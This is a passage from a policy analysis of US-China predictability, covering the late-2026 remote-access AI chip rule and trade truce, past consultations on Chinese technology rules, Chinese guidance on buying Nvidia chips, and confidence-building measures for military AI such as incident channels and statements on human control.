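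It is harder to say whether the rule breached an agreement. It did not revive any suspended measure, and the published terms of the truce do not seem to include an American promise not to impose new chip controls. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. If that bargain exists, the Chinese complaint has some force, but outsiders cannot check it, and the two governments may remember it differently. They had already disagreed in this way over the affiliates rule. A truce that does not define a "new" measure is likely to produce this argument again, because almost any tightening of an export control can be described as closing a loophole.

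The rule's direction was at least partly predictable. Wiley calls it "long-awaited", and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Morrison Foerster says observers had generally expected some of its provisions but not others. A careful Chinese analyst could probably have predicted a remote access rule at some point, but would have had more trouble predicting the date, since governments usually avoid this kind of step in the week of a summit.

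It is unknown whether Washington told Beijing beforehand. Neither the American press release nor the Chinese statements of 17 November mention a warning. Officials could have given one when He Lifeng spoke with Bessent and Greer by video on 6 November, or when the Board of Trade met on the 13th. China's wording is slight evidence that it was surprised, but MOFCOM would probably have protested in the same words if it had known.

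It is also unclear whether Washington had anything to disclose on 6 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia that came to a head the following week. But the rule is 132 pages long and highly technical, so officials had very likely drafted much of it before then. Most plausibly, they already had a draft and chose when to publish it because of the scandal. If so, Bessent could have told He that Washington was working on a remote access rule, though perhaps not that it would appear before the summit.

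On 24 November, eight days after the rule, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, although letting the suspension lapse would have been the easiest way to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Beijing may have retaliated less visibly, for example by approving rare-earth licences more slowly, and its threat of countermeasures still stands.

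This restraint is some evidence that a truce gives a government a reason not to escalate. Restoring the minerals ban in late November would have put the suspension of the affiliates rule and Beijing's wider trade talks at risk. However, the tariff truce agreed in Geneva did not stop China from announcing its rare-earth controls in October 2025. But the affiliates rule affected thousands of companies at once, while the remote access rule leaves Chinese companies several legal ways to get computing power. Beijing may also have wanted to keep the minerals ban in reserve for the January talks.

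### Why a negotiator may be unable to promise policy

If He had asked on 6 November for a promise that no new chip rule would appear before the summit, Bessent probably could not have given one and kept it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished between governments that break agreements because they want to and those that break them because people at home will not let them comply, which he called involuntary defection. A rival that sees only the broken promise can easily mistake involuntary defection for bad faith.

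Bessent negotiated the truce, but he also ran the Treasury, one of the two bodies behind the November rule that strained it. In its own press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The division of roles between Treasury as negotiator and Commerce as rule-writer therefore does not fully explain the strain.

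The wording of the press release probably reflects a quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. In the week before the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent then said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension, said he understood "both sides of it", and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

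On that account, Commerce had delayed a control for the sake of the relationship and Treasury had pushed for one, the reverse of what most outsiders would have guessed. Trump was only speculating about Lutnick's motives, and Lutnick had good reason to welcome the explanation. Still, a Chinese official who assumed that Treasury is the moderate department would have made the wrong forecast. A scandal can change a department's position, and a dialogue that keeps Beijing in touch with only one department gives it at best a partial view of US policy.

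Congress limits what any of these officials can promise. Besides the House bill on remote access, senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, having Commerce track chips after export, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. The president can veto a bill, but members who believe truces trade away security can also hold hearings and attach conditions to spending laws. Morrison Foerster notes that predictions of intense congressional oversight were part of the background to the rule. By acting first, the administration may have hoped to weaken the case for legislation that would have restricted it for longer.

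Courts can also undo a bargain. The tariffs that Washington agreed to keep suspended in 2025 rested on an emergency powers law, and courts later found that the law did not authorise them. American officials have talked of replacing them with tariffs under Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices. China's tariff commission said in November that it would adjust its own tariffs in response to what Washington did. The commission's extension therefore runs until January only if the United States does not reimpose the tariffs under another law.

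American export control law makes it easy to suspend controls and to impose new ones. BIS suspended the affiliates rule without prior notice or public comment, under the same legal exemption it used to issue the remote access rule. A negotiator can therefore deliver a suspension within days, but cannot point to any procedure that would slow the next control.

Outsiders know much less about divisions on the Chinese side. MOFCOM issues the announcements, but party bodies led by Xi or his close colleagues set the direction on national security and technology. When MOFCOM extended the minerals suspension, it said it was acting "upon approval", which implies that even a two-month renewal needed consent from above. He Lifeng belongs to the party's Politburo as well as the cabinet, so he can probably speak for more of the system than a commerce minister could. It is not known outside China how often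 the security bodies overrule him.

Chinese agencies appear to coordinate well once the leadership has decided. On 9 November the tariff commission, the transport ministry and MOFCOM all announced their extensions, and on 17 November two ministries condemned the American rule in very similar terms. This shows that Beijing can carry out a deal and keep to a common line, but it is little evidence of how easily the deal could change. A Chinese negotiator does not have to worry about a hostile legislature or court, which also means that neither would stand in the way if Xi decided to end the truce tomorrow.

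The truce also leaves uncertain how officials will carry it out. Chinese officials who approve magnet exports can keep to a suspension of controls and still take months over each application. American officials who complain about slow shipments often cannot tell whether Beijing ordered the delay, an overworked office caused it, or a lower-level official is being cautious. The truce also does not cover Chinese authorities' guidance to companies on buying American chips, which can affect trade as much as an export rule.

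### Deals that depend on two leaders

When governments are internally divided, one option is to have the leaders make the deal, since they can overrule everyone else. BIS suspended the affiliates rule six weeks after publishing it because Trump had agreed to do so, and a working group of officials probably could not have achieved the same. A promise between presidents also gives subordinates on both sides a clear instruction. China's tariff commission said its November extension carried out what the leaders had agreed in Washington.

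But the leaders' agreement did not stop the remote access rule from appearing three days before they met. Trump either approved the timing or did not object to it. The meeting did not delay the rule either, since it took effect the same day. The leaders had stabilised only the measures on the suspension list, for which officials had precise texts and dates. The "consensus" on chips that MOFCOM appealed to has no published wording, and Trump may not have thought it covered data centres in Malaysia.

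Ng reported that in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, that assurance lasts only while both men are in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi faces no term limit, but he is in his seventies and has no obvious successor. A Chinese ministry planning its chip supply for 2030 can learn almost nothing from how well the two men get on.

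A personal deal also ties separate policies together. Port fees, tariffs, rare earths and subsidiaries of listed companies are largely unrelated, yet nearly all the suspensions end within the same two days in January. Each side would lose more by abandoning the whole package, which probably makes a deliberate break less likely. But a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan, could bring every measure back at once.

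Trump and Xi could reduce this dependence by replacing the stays with repeals. If BIS withdrew the affiliates rule, a later administration would have to write and defend a new one, whereas a stayed rule returns if the administration does nothing. China could do the same with its October 2025 controls. Neither government has proposed this, perhaps because each would lose the threat that keeps the other in the truce.

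## Consultation on civilian AI and technology regulation

Unlike most export controls, civilian technology rules often appear first as drafts, so a foreign government can try to change them before they take effect. Typically, a ministry publishes the draft or notifies other governments of it, foreign officials and companies send comments, and diplomats raise objections in talks. The ministry then keeps, changes or shelves the rule.

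A published draft helps outsiders foresee policy even if the ministry ignores every comment. Talks may also show how firmly the ministry is committed to the draft. But successful lobbying makes the draft a worse guide to the final rule, since nobody can be sure which parts will remain.

### The World Trade Organization procedure

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about the characteristics of products. If a draft regulation could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard, a member must notify the others while it can still amend the text. The committee that oversees the agreement recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments, and members should normally leave six months between publishing a final rule and applying it. Prévost (2013) notes in *Transparency obligations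 under the TBT Agreement* that the committee calls transparency a "fundamental pillar" of the agreement.

If written comments achieve nothing, a government can raise a "specific trade concern" before the whole committee. China too raised a concern in June 2023, about a draft EU regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products, according to the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023).

The agreement treats national security as a legitimate reason to regulate, and a member facing an urgent security problem can skip the comment period and notify the others afterwards. Members can also withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. The agreement doesn't cover services or government purchasing specifications. Excluding services leaves a large gap for AI, because a chatbot is mostly a service, and the WTO's services agreement requires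 members to report new rules but not to circulate drafts. The EU still notified its draft AI Act in 2021.

Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini (2020), in *The role of WTO committees through the lens of specific trade concerns*, studied 555 trade concerns that WTO members raised between 1995 and 2018. Governments mostly sought information about measures that others had already notified, which suggests that notifications leave out much of what they need to know. When they challenged a measure's legality, it was usually still a draft. The study concludes that raising concerns helps governments settle them without litigation. Grant and Arita (2026) found that members resolved most concerns under a parallel procedure for food safety rules between 1995 and 2014, though some lasted more than a decade.

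These studies do not show how often consultation changes a draft. A concern can go away because the regulator amended the rule, because it explained the rule better, or because exporters gave up and complied. Governments also raise only the concerns they think worth the trouble. In 2015 members sent 1,988 notifications and discussed 86 concerns, according to the WTO's *Twenty-First Annual Review of the Implementation and Operation of the TBT Agreement* (2016), so they contested at most about 4% of that year's drafts. Governments had notified only 49% of the measures under discussion, compared with a long-run average of 68%, which means members often learn about a troublesome rule some other way.

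### Wireless encryption, 2003–04

In 2003 China announced that all wireless network equipment sold in the country would have to use its own encryption standard, WAPI. Eastwood, introducing a conference panel on the case, explained that the government gave the algorithm only to selected Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, so foreign companies would have had to work with one of them. American officials feared that the requirement would force companies to hand over technology.

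Beijing had already moved the deadline from December 2003 to June 2004 in response to lobbying, according to The Register (2004). Vice President Dick Cheney raised the issue with Chinese officials in April 2004 (Rollins 2004). Later that month, the two sides discussed it at the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a regular meeting led by American cabinet members and a Chinese vice premier. There, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise the standard in light of Chinese and foreign comments, and take part in international standards bodies, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2004).

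China did not bring back the general requirement, but it did not abandon WAPI after international standards bodies rejected it in 2006. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and the first iPhones Apple officially sold in China that year had no Wi-Fi. USTR's *2015 Report to Congress China WTO Compliance* (2015) says talks had made "minimal progress" on China's separate national standards, including those for Wi-Fi.

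### Procurement preferences, 2009–11

In November 2009 China set up a system for accrediting "indigenous innovation" products, which were to get preference in government purchasing. According to an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks (2010), accredited products could contain only locally owned intellectual property, and their trademarks had to be registered first in China, so few foreign companies could have qualified.

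China had not joined the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement, so Washington could not rely much on WTO law and raised the matter in bilateral talks instead. President Hu Jintao promised on a visit to the United States in January 2011 that China would not link innovation policy to procurement. That May, at the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue, Chinese officials pledged to stop using catalogues of favoured products at every level of government, according to the US-China Business Council's *Domestic Innovation and Government Procurement Policies*.

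Beijing then acted on the promises. In June the Finance Ministry and other agencies cancelled three of the rules, which an American business group called an important concession (Fox Business, *China eases government procurement rules after U.S. pressure*, 2011). On 17 November the State Council told provincial and local governments to stop linking innovation to procurement, according to the US-China Business Council's *Indigenous Innovation and Procurement Progress Report* (2013). Local governments were due to report back by the end of the year, but the US-China Business Council's *Indigenous Innovation and Procurement Progress Report 2014* (2014) found that some had still not announced that they had complied.

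This was probably the most successful of the three negotiations, because it produced a written order from the central government with a deadline. Even so, USTR's 2015 report says similar preferences were "proliferating" outside procurement. For example, China had offered faster approval to innovative drugs if their makers moved production there.

### Bank technology, 2014–15

In late 2014 China's banking regulator and its industry ministry issued guidelines requiring 75% of the technology in banks to be "secure and controllable" by 2019. An annex set a separate target for each of more than 60 kinds of product. Firewalls had a target of 100% and had to use Chinese-owned intellectual property.

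During US Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew's visit to Beijing in March 2015, a senior Treasury official said China had agreed to a delay, according to the South China Morning Post's *China suspends bank technology restrictions opposed by US*. The regulator suspended the guidelines on 13 April. USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* reports that a Chinese internet official told foreign trade associations the guidelines needed revision, but that the government would still require the regulator to improve security in banks.

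American pressure may not have been decisive. The Star's *China suspends bank-technology rules that sparked backlash* (2015) attributes the suspension to feedback from banks, and cites analysts who thought much of the opposition came from Chinese banks, whose critical systems ran on IBM servers and Oracle databases. If the banks had persuaded the regulator before Lew arrived, Beijing could have presented the suspension as a concession even though it had already decided on it.

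Later in 2015 China made broader promises that its banks would be free to buy technology from any country and that it would notify the WTO of similar draft rules for insurers. Yet Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that in January 2017 American trade officials still listed "secure and controllable" policies among their unresolved concerns. By then China had passed its Cybersecurity Law, which provides for national security reviews of technology purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. In 2023, after a security review, Chinese regulators told those operators to stop buying from the American chipmaker Micron. In an unpublished 2022 directive known as Document 79, China reportedly told state companies, including those in finance, to replace foreign software by 2027.

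### Whether talks changed the direction of policy

In each dispute the United States obtained the suspension or repeal of a particular measure, but China later pursued a similar aim by other means. Talks therefore seem to have changed the methods and timing of Chinese policy more than its direction. This still had some value, since foreign companies kept selling to Chinese banks for years and the Cybersecurity Law did not contain a 75% quota.

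Three times, Beijing did not apply a rule on schedule, but it kept trying to replace foreign technology. Talks hardly helped analysts predict that it would keep trying, because Beijing stated the aim publicly. In September 2015, five months after Beijing suspended the bank guidelines, the State Council set 2020 as the date for adopting "secure and controllable" products in critical departments.

These cases probably overstate what consultation can do. They are famous partly because senior American officials intervened and China gave way. China also needed foreign technology more then than it does now. In May 2011 a witness told the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, that dialogue would work best if China began to reconsider its policies "for its own reasons", and the bank dispute fits that description well.

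Promises about procedure may help outsiders more than changes to a single rule, because they also apply to future rules. According to USTR's *U.S. Fact Sheet* (2015), China agreed in November 2015 to allow at least 30 days for comments on drug and medical device rules and to publish drafts of binding measures on its semiconductor industry. Such promises do not cover everything. The State Council had issued its policy on innovative drugs that same year without asking for comments, and a promise about "legally binding" measures does not apply to informal instructions.

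### What outsiders can foresee in AI regulation

China's AI rules are fairly easy to predict because the Cyberspace Administration usually publishes drafts and takes comments for about a month. It released draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. An analyst who had read the draft would have known that providers would need a security assessment and would be responsible for what their models produced. But the final rule was less strict than the draft. The draft required generated content to be accurate, whereas the final rule asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public. Analysts had even more notice of the labelling rules, which were published in draft in September 2024 and took effect a year later.

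Technical standards supply much of the detail. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published security requirements for generative AI that called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Such standards are formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow them because officials can use them to judge filings.

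China's legislative plans are less reliable. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Outsiders also know little about how strictly officials will judge a model, or whether a foreign company that met every published requirement would get approval. Uncertainty about China's civilian AI rules therefore comes mainly from policy that is unclear rather than undisclosed, although the leadership's discussions about an AI law are also private.

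In the United States, the main problem is undecided policy. A president can issue an executive order without first publishing a draft, and the next president can revoke it in a day. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Trump's party had promised the repeal during the campaign, so Chinese officials could foresee it if they knew who would win the election.

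State laws give more notice. In September 2025 California passed a law, effective the following January, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its text is precise, but courts can still block state laws and legislatures can change them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado's legislature postponed the state's own AI law by five months before it could take effect.

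Outsiders have difficulty predicting what Congress will do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on the enforcement of most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Members have since introduced competing bills on advanced AI, but Congress has not passed a general AI law. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

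Bessent could explain all this to He Lifeng but could not promise what California or the Senate will do. Xi called in July for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a joint rulebook unlikely soon. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the October panel reported by China Daily that standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control. As another modest step, each government could give the other a yearly list of planned AI rules, with the responsible office and expected dates. Washington already publishes a list of planned federal regulations twice a year, though the dates often slip and it leaves out executive orders.

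### Unpublished guidance on American chips

China's policy on buying American chips has been much harder to predict than its published AI rules. In the summer of 2025, after Washington again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which was designed to comply with earlier American controls, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging its use, especially for government work. The notices did not ban the chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) and a longer version in Advisor Perspectives (2025). In some notices, the authorities asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips and whether they had found security problems.

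American officials seem to have misjudged what Beijing wanted. Several said they had reopened H20 sales as part of a deal for rare-earth magnets, but Beijing publicly indicated that the sales were not part of any bilateral deal. If Beijing had not asked for the H20, Washington gave up a restriction and may have got little in return. Regular consultation might have prevented that mistake, although Chinese negotiators would have had little reason to admit that they did not value the concession.

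The same thing happened on a larger scale with the more powerful H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. In the first half of January 2026, press reports first described a temporary freeze on purchases, then said approval was expected within the quarter, and then described a rule that companies should buy the chip only when "necessary". Officials did not define the word, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Customs officers were also telling agents that the chip could not enter the country. One person quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* called it "basically a ban for now", but officials did not explain it or say how long it would last.

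In July Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they said how many they needed and why. The government had not yet settled the total, which might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of computing power for training without giving up on self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

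In early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

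Outsiders cannot measure the policy's effects well. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. At the price reported in January, about $27,000 each, that is roughly 90,000 chips, far fewer than the number reportedly in Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet sold most of those chips or had booked the sales earlier, or one of the figures is wrong. Bessent's remark in November that Chinese orders were few is also incomplete, since Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January. Beijing's restrictions probably explain much of the difference.

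The vagueness is probably partly deliberate. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said Beijing seemed to be "using regulatory uncertainty" about the H20 to reserve enough of the market for Huawei while letting companies buy what they still needed. Vague guidance also lets officials change course without announcing a reversal. But some of the uncertainty seems to have come from indecision, since officials were still working out a total in July.

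WTO procedures are of little use against unpublished instructions. A member cannot comment on an unpublished draft, and to bring a case it would first have to prove that the instruction exists. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to enforce only trade measures that it had published, but Beijing could argue that suggesting companies buy chips only when necessary is not enforcement.

### What a dialogue could ask

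American officials would probably learn little by asking whether China discourages purchases of Nvidia chips. When a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry on 12 November 2026 about a Chinese university's reported purchase of Nvidia H200s, the spokesperson said she was unaware of the case and criticised American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

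Narrower questions would be easier to answer. Washington could ask which agency approves purchases, whether a new instruction applies to existing orders, which uses count as necessary, and when Chinese officials will next review the total. If they have not settled the total, they could at least say who will decide it and by when. The two governments could also exchange quarterly figures for the chips Washington licenses and the chips Beijing admits. Each could compare the other's figures with Nvidia's reported sales, which would make it harder for either to mislead the other.

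The most useful question for Washington to ask may be how Beijing would treat a chip with location tracking. American officials have considered such tracking as a way to catch smugglers, and members of Congress have proposed requiring it. Chinese officials worry that Nvidia's chips could contain location tracking or a remote shutdown function, which Nvidia denies. Washington should ask before requiring the feature, since the answer could determine whether Chinese companies may buy the chip at all.

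These questions would probably have to go to officials outside the current trade talks. MOFCOM takes part in those talks, but the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, seem more closely involved in chip purchases. Beijing could reasonably ask for similar answers in return, because Washington also makes policy by private letter. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need an export licence, and the public found out when Nvidia disclosed it to investors.

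## Military AI: doctrine exchanges, notifications and incident channels

Outsiders can use Nvidia's published sales as a rough check on Chinese chip policy, but they have no comparable check on military AI. A satellite photograph of a drone does not show whether the drone chooses its own targets, and engineers can change that overnight with a software update.

Rival militaries have tried to reduce this kind of uncertainty in three ways. They explain their doctrine, which gives the other side a rough idea of how their forces would act in future situations. They give notice of exercises and missile tests, so that the other side does not mistake them for an attack. And they contact the other side during an incident, when it needs to know what has just happened and what is likely to happen in the next few hours.

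A military can do well at doctrine exchanges, notifications or incident channels and badly at the other two. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, the Pentagon said it had received some advance notice and welcomed it. The notice did not include China's reasons for building so many more nuclear missiles. China carried out another Pacific test in July 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still describes China's motives for expanding its nuclear forces as uncertain.

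### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed and blocked one another, and pilots made low passes over the other side's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two navies negotiated a set of rules, which their governments signed in Moscow in May 1972 as the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

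Under the agreement, captains stay well clear of the other side's ships and use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. They do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots do not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each government also announces activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead. The negotiators could not agree on a fixed minimum distance between ships, so they left the distance to the captains' judgment.

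Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents, often with photographs and film. Between meetings they sent complaints through naval attachés, which kept most disputes out of the newspapers. The reviews continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

In one widely cited comparison, serious incidents at sea fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983, even though the Soviet fleet had grown. These are American figures, and relations had also improved in the early 1970s for other reasons, so the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably explains only part of the decline. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

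The agreement had two advantages that are hard to reproduce. Both navies operated around the world, so each had as much to fear from reckless captains as the other. The rules also covered behaviour that a sailor could film, so an officer who complained that a destroyer had aimed its guns could bring evidence to the next review, and nobody had to establish the captain's intent.

### The Vienna Document before the invasion of Ukraine

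The Vienna Document covers land and air forces in Europe, including western Russia. European and North American governments adopted it in 1990 and last updated it in 2011. The process included doctrine from the start. In January 1990, senior officers from 35 countries, including the heads of the American and Soviet armed forces, attended a seminar in Vienna to compare their military doctrines.

Every December the participating states exchange data on the location, manpower and main equipment of their forces. They give at least 42 days' notice of any exercise that involves 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. If a government sees unusual military activity, it can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting. However, a state that orders a surprise exercise to test its own troops does not have to announce it until it begins, and Russia used this exemption often.

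In April 2021 Ukraine asked Russia to explain a build-up of troops near the border. Russia did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then called, and it later withdrew some of the troops. In February 2022 Ukraine asked again, and Russia again gave no explanation before invading on 24 February. Belarus, where many of the Russian troops were supposedly on exercise, answered questions from the Baltic states, but its answers contained no hint of an invasion.

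The procedure therefore produced much the same response before a partial withdrawal as before a war. An analyst who took Russia's silence as a sign of invasion in spring 2021 would have been wrong, as would one who learned from that mistake and dismissed the silence in February 2022. The United States did predict the invasion, but it relied on satellites and secret intelligence. Data exchanges may have helped a little by showing where Russian units were normally based, but they could not force a government planning a surprise attack to announce it.

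### The 2014 memoranda

In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed two non-binding memoranda. One sets rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and the ministries added rules for aircraft to it in 2015. The other concerns notification of major military activities, and one of its annexes covers major developments in security policy and strategy. This annex comes closer than any other military arrangement between the two countries to a promise of policy predictability. A ministry could use it to explain a new defence white paper or strategy, for example.

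The annex is a weak promise because notification is voluntary and each ministry decides what counts as a major development. A briefing on a published white paper can clarify a policy but discloses no new decision. Military AI would fit the annex well. The Pentagon could have used it to explain the January 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons, but China had suspended the regular defence policy talks five months earlier. There is no public sign that such a briefing took place.

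The rules of behaviour also have a worse record than the 1972 agreement. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft by Chinese pilots in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Chinese military objects to the American flights themselves, most of which take place near China's coast. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) explain that Chinese leaders think codes of conduct legitimise American operations that they want to stop. On this view, safety rules encourage the United States to take more risks, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed.

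### Unanswered calls

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. Freeman and McFarland trace how Beijing has used them. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador.

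During the crisis over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top US general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China then cancelled talks between regional commanders and suspended the regular talks on defence policy and safety at sea. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused another call from Austin, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". That June the Chinese defence minister, who was under American sanctions, declined to meet Austin in Singapore. The presidents agreed in November 2023 to reopen military contacts, though a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described progress as slow.

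The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to start a crisis with China before the American election. Unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon that Beijing was worried. China seems to have taken the call because it thought an American attack was possible and wanted to know whether one was coming. In 2023 China's own balloon had caused the incident, and Beijing had little to gain from an awkward conversation.

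Freeman and McFarland also point out that junior Chinese officers have little authority to speak for their government and risk accusations of foreign influence if they do. As a result, nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That would be a serious problem for any channel meant for AI incidents. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate", and in September 2026 they were still working on a memorandum about crisis communication.

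### Two statements on human control

The United States and China took their first joint position on military AI on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's summary of the meeting included the same point.

Bessent described the second in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne, he gave three versions: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover even a drone's decision about which way to turn. The other two would leave out most of what armed forces do every day, and Bessent did not explain what makes an action major.

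| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any military decision, or only major actions |
| Human role | Control | Involvement |
| American source | White House summary | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary with the same point | No matching text found; Xi called for human control of AI in general |

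China does not seem to have confirmed Bessent's version. According to EconoTimes, Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the Chinese account of the September summit had used nearly the same words. Such a general appeal is compatible with what Bessent described but does not commit the Chinese military to anything specific. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

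The Lima statement is narrower and more useful. Only a few people in each country can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither government had shown any wish to hand that power to a machine. A promise not to do so was therefore easy to give and probably true, but it hardly changed anyone's forecast. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that the two leaders addressed the question most people think of first, whether a leader might let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. They did not address AI that analyses warning data or recommends targets before a human decides. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has written that both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

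A case from spring 2026 shows that human involvement can guarantee little. CNN reported that American forces in the Middle East had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, writes that aircraft were already in the air when a closer review revealed the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry paid less attention to this than to imaginary disasters.

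Humans were involved at every stage of that operation. An analyst wrote the request, officers circulated the report and commanders sent the aircraft. The operation would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions. Beijing therefore learns almost nothing from the understanding about how much American officers check a model's output before acting on it, and that checking is what mattered to the ship's crew.

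Neither government can verify that the other keeps its promises about military AI. Inspectors could count missiles under the old arms control treaties, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and a commander who approves a hundred targets in a minute is formally involved in each decision without having time to judge it. At best, a rival can compare the promises with what the other side's officers publish and say in training, or with what is revealed after an accident.

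If a government believed a rival's promise of human control, accidents could become more dangerous. For example, if Chinese officials were convinced that no American system starts a major operation without a human order, they would have more reason to conclude that an attack caused by a malfunction had been ordered. Any statement on human control should therefore come with an admission that systems can fail and a way to report failures.

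### Who would send an alert, and about what

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is supposed to provide this, but the two governments have not published its rules. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could misread a technical failure as an attack.

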